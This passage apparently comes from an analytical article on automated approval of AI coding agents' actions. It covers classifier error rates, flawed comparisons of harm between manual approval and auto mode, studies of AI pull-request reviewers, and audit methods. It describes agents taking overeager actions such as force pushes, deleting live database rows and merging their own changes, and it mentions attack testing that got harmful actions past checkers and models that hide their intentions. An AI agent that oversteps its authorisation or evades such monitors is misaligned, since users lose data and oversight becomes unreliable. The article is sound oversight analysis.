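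| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

In a session with 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block 17, while both stages would block about one. With both stages, users get far fewer interruptions, but the classifier misses more than twice as many overeager actions as the first stage alone. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of overeager actions in a test with artificial cases, but this result isn't directly comparable.

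The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to a force push. Approved plans cause the same problem. Both companies also report that attack testing revealed ways to get harmful actions past their checkers, and they have been working to fix these weaknesses.

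At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". False blocks alone could produce that figure. If the classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 such actions will include at least one false block.

### Did auto mode do less harm in real use?

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

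These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the system flags. As an example with invented numbers, suppose both modes cause serious harm equally often and the system flags every harmful session, but flags more harmless sessions in auto mode.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
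| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Share of flagged sessions with such harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |

This could happen if, for example, a blocked attempt makes a session look suspicious even though it did no damage. Anthropic doesn't explain what makes its system flag a session.

People also use the two modes for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, describes an engineer at Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Anthropic recommends this practice. Manual sessions may therefore include more of the work that could cause serious harm. A comparison of the two modes could also be biased in the opposite direction, because auto mode sessions may last longer and have more time to go wrong.

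Anthropic could get a much better answer by choosing at random which new users start in auto mode, then grading a random sample of all their sessions.

### AI reviewers for pull requests

AI reviewers can also read a diff of finished code and comment on it. Such reviews spread to most pull requests at the company that doubled its output. At OpenAI, an AI reviewer checks every internal pull request. OpenAI accepted slightly more missed faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a tool that is slow or noisy.

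*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,109 pull requests from the AIDev dataset that had review comments. It compared reviewers using the 2,456 pull requests whose reviewers commented but did not formally approve, reject or request changes. Projects merged 68.4% of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed, compared with 45.2% of the 281 that only automated tools had reviewed.

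Merge rates don't measure the quality of review, though. A reviewer that praised every change would have a high merge rate if the project believed it, and a reviewer that found serious faults would have a lower one. Cause and effect may also be reversed. Maintainers may comment on the pull requests they want and ignore the rest, so the ones with only an automated review are those nobody was going to merge. A fair test would use changes with known faults and count how many each reviewer found.

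Chowdhury and colleagues also suggest that noisy comments contributed to the lower merge rate. They looked at the 98 pull requests that had only automated reviews and were closed without merging. In 60% of these, no more than 30% of the comments raised an important problem, as judged mainly by keywords. But they didn't measure comments on merged requests or comments written by people, so they can't show that noise made the difference. An earlier study they cite is more telling. In that study, developers acted on 60% of human comments and between 0.9% and 19.2% of automated ones, depending on the tool.

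AI review may not reduce maintainers' work either. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, followed 689 maintainers of Python projects who began using GitHub's Copilot reviewer and compared them with maintainers who hadn't. The adopters then reviewed about 10% more pull requests, with about 14% more review comments on each. Pull requests from people merged slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them, but those from bots merged more slowly. Xu and colleagues suggest that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to submit more. The increase in people's submissions faded after the first month, while bots' submissions kept rising.

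Maintainers chose when to adopt the tool, and some may have done so because they expected a busy period. The study also counts requests and comments, not hours. If Copilot catches the simple faults first, a maintainer might handle 10% more requests in less time. Only 13 of the 119 bot accounts were AI agents, and most of the others made routine changes by fixed rules, so the result for bots is weak evidence about coding agents.

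### Objections to automated approval

An automated checker may make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. By default, Claude Code's classifier is another Claude model, and Codex's reviewer is another OpenAI model. Suppose an agent and its checker each mistake one in ten dangerous actions for safe ones. One in 100 dangerous actions gets through if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does if they misjudge the same actions.

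Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. The main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval request as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to judge the request. A separate reviewer helps when the main agent oversteps to finish the task, but not when both models lack the same fact. If neither has been told that a server with "test" in its name holds live invoices, both will treat it as safe to wipe. OpenAI also warns that Auto-review isn't designed to stop a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

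An action can also be safe but unwanted. An engineer at Garner Health, another of the companies in Vorwerck's article, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages, because he doesn't want Claude to act for him when he is "communicating with another person". If the manager asked the assistant to "deal with the renewal", a classifier that checks for damage isn't designed to stop a polite email accepting the packaging supplier's new terms. Users can require approval for a type of action, as the engineer did, but they have to think of it beforehand. Edits to project files don't reach the classifier, so it wouldn't stop an agent that rewrote the tax calculation while fixing the invoice date.

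Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody approved the action. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," said the Gusto engineer who checks live infrastructure by hand. That is reasonable for someone who knows the risks and chose auto mode, but less fair to someone whose software switched to it by default and who never had a chance to refuse the command that did the damage. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", but that doesn't settle who should pay for the lost data.

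Bodkin and colleagues argue that whoever directed the work and accepted the result should be accountable for all of it, however much an AI did. They cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996) in which people who felt accountable checked more carefully and showed less automation bias. But accountability only improves checking if the person gets something she can check.

### Where should people spend their attention?

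If software approves most actions, people can examine a few of them properly. The simplest way to choose them is at random. A random sample includes actions that the classifier marked as safe, so it can reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to look for.

Checking a random sample is a good way to find common problems but not rare ones. If a share f of the items is faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty item in a sample of n is 1 − (1 − f)^n. When a quarter of the items are faulty, 17 checks give a 99% chance. When 5% are faulty, it takes 90 checks. If one auto-approved action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer would have to read about 4,600 for the same 99% chance. So a team should choose some items for their risk, such as changes to payments, and the rest at random.

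A company can measure how much a check misses by planting errors. Anthropic did this when it showed the same dangerous commands to its paid testers and its classifier. Suppose a company slips 40 faulty changes into its normal work over three months, and reviewers catch 24, or 60%. If they also found 12 real faults, there were probably about 20 in total, and about eight got through. This assumes that planted faults are as hard to find as real ones. With only 40 planted faults, the catch rate is also uncertain, at somewhere between 45% and 74%. The company has to remove every planted fault before it does damage, and reviewers spend time on changes that nobody needed.

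Neither method shows whether people understand the work they have accepted. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose for AI companies would test this:

1. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, at random or because of warning signs, and study it.
2. They give the people responsible too little notice to learn what they should already have known.
3. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain the design, how the code behaves and why they made their main decisions. They may use AI to find and display the work, but not to produce answers.
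4. For each important aspect, at least one person has to give an adequate answer.
5. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they have filled the gap.

Failing an audit wouldn't count against anyone's performance review, since people who fear punishment may hide what they don't know. The audits would be expensive, because the auditors need as much expertise as the people they question. A team could also pass too easily if each member understands only one part. In the earlier invoice example, one developer could explain the rounding and another the bulk orders, and the auditors would find the tax error only if they asked how the two changes interact. Bodkin and colleagues propose these audits but report no trial of them.

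### What is left for a person to approve?

At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. He approved none of the steps in between, but the pull requests are still proposals until someone merges them.

An agent could sometimes bypass that last gate. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks the agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved. In March, it also blocked the agent from uploading changes straight to the main branch, but the current rules allow this. The agent could therefore skip the pull request unless the project's own settings prevent it or the developer has added a rule that requires her approval.

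As with the tampered build script, the diff wouldn't reveal any side effects of the overnight work. When people approved each action, they at least had a chance to stop such effects. In auto mode, the classifier has to catch them or the sandbox has to prevent them.

The agent's software could attach a short record of the night's work to each pull request. Nobody would read all 720 approval requests in OpenAI's example, but a reviewer could read the seven denials and 20 randomly chosen approvals. The denials would show her where the agent had tried to go too far, and the approvals would give her a rough idea of whether the automated checker was approving the right things.

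She may have little time for this. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its business plans complete about 25% more pull requests. More productive developers choosing the mode may explain some of that, but any real increase gives reviewers more to read at the one point where a person still decides.

For office work, Anthropic has kept more of the individual approvals in at least one product. In October 2026, it opened a preview of Claude Duet, an assistant that looks for things to do in a user's connected accounts. According to Inc. Russia, it can read, draft and work by itself, but it shows the user any message, payment, signature or deletion and waits for consent, even though the same classifier that protects Claude Code also checks its actions. With Claude's Gmail connector in Auto mode, by contrast, an email such as the manager's cancellation letter can go out without her approval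 if the automated check doesn't flag it.
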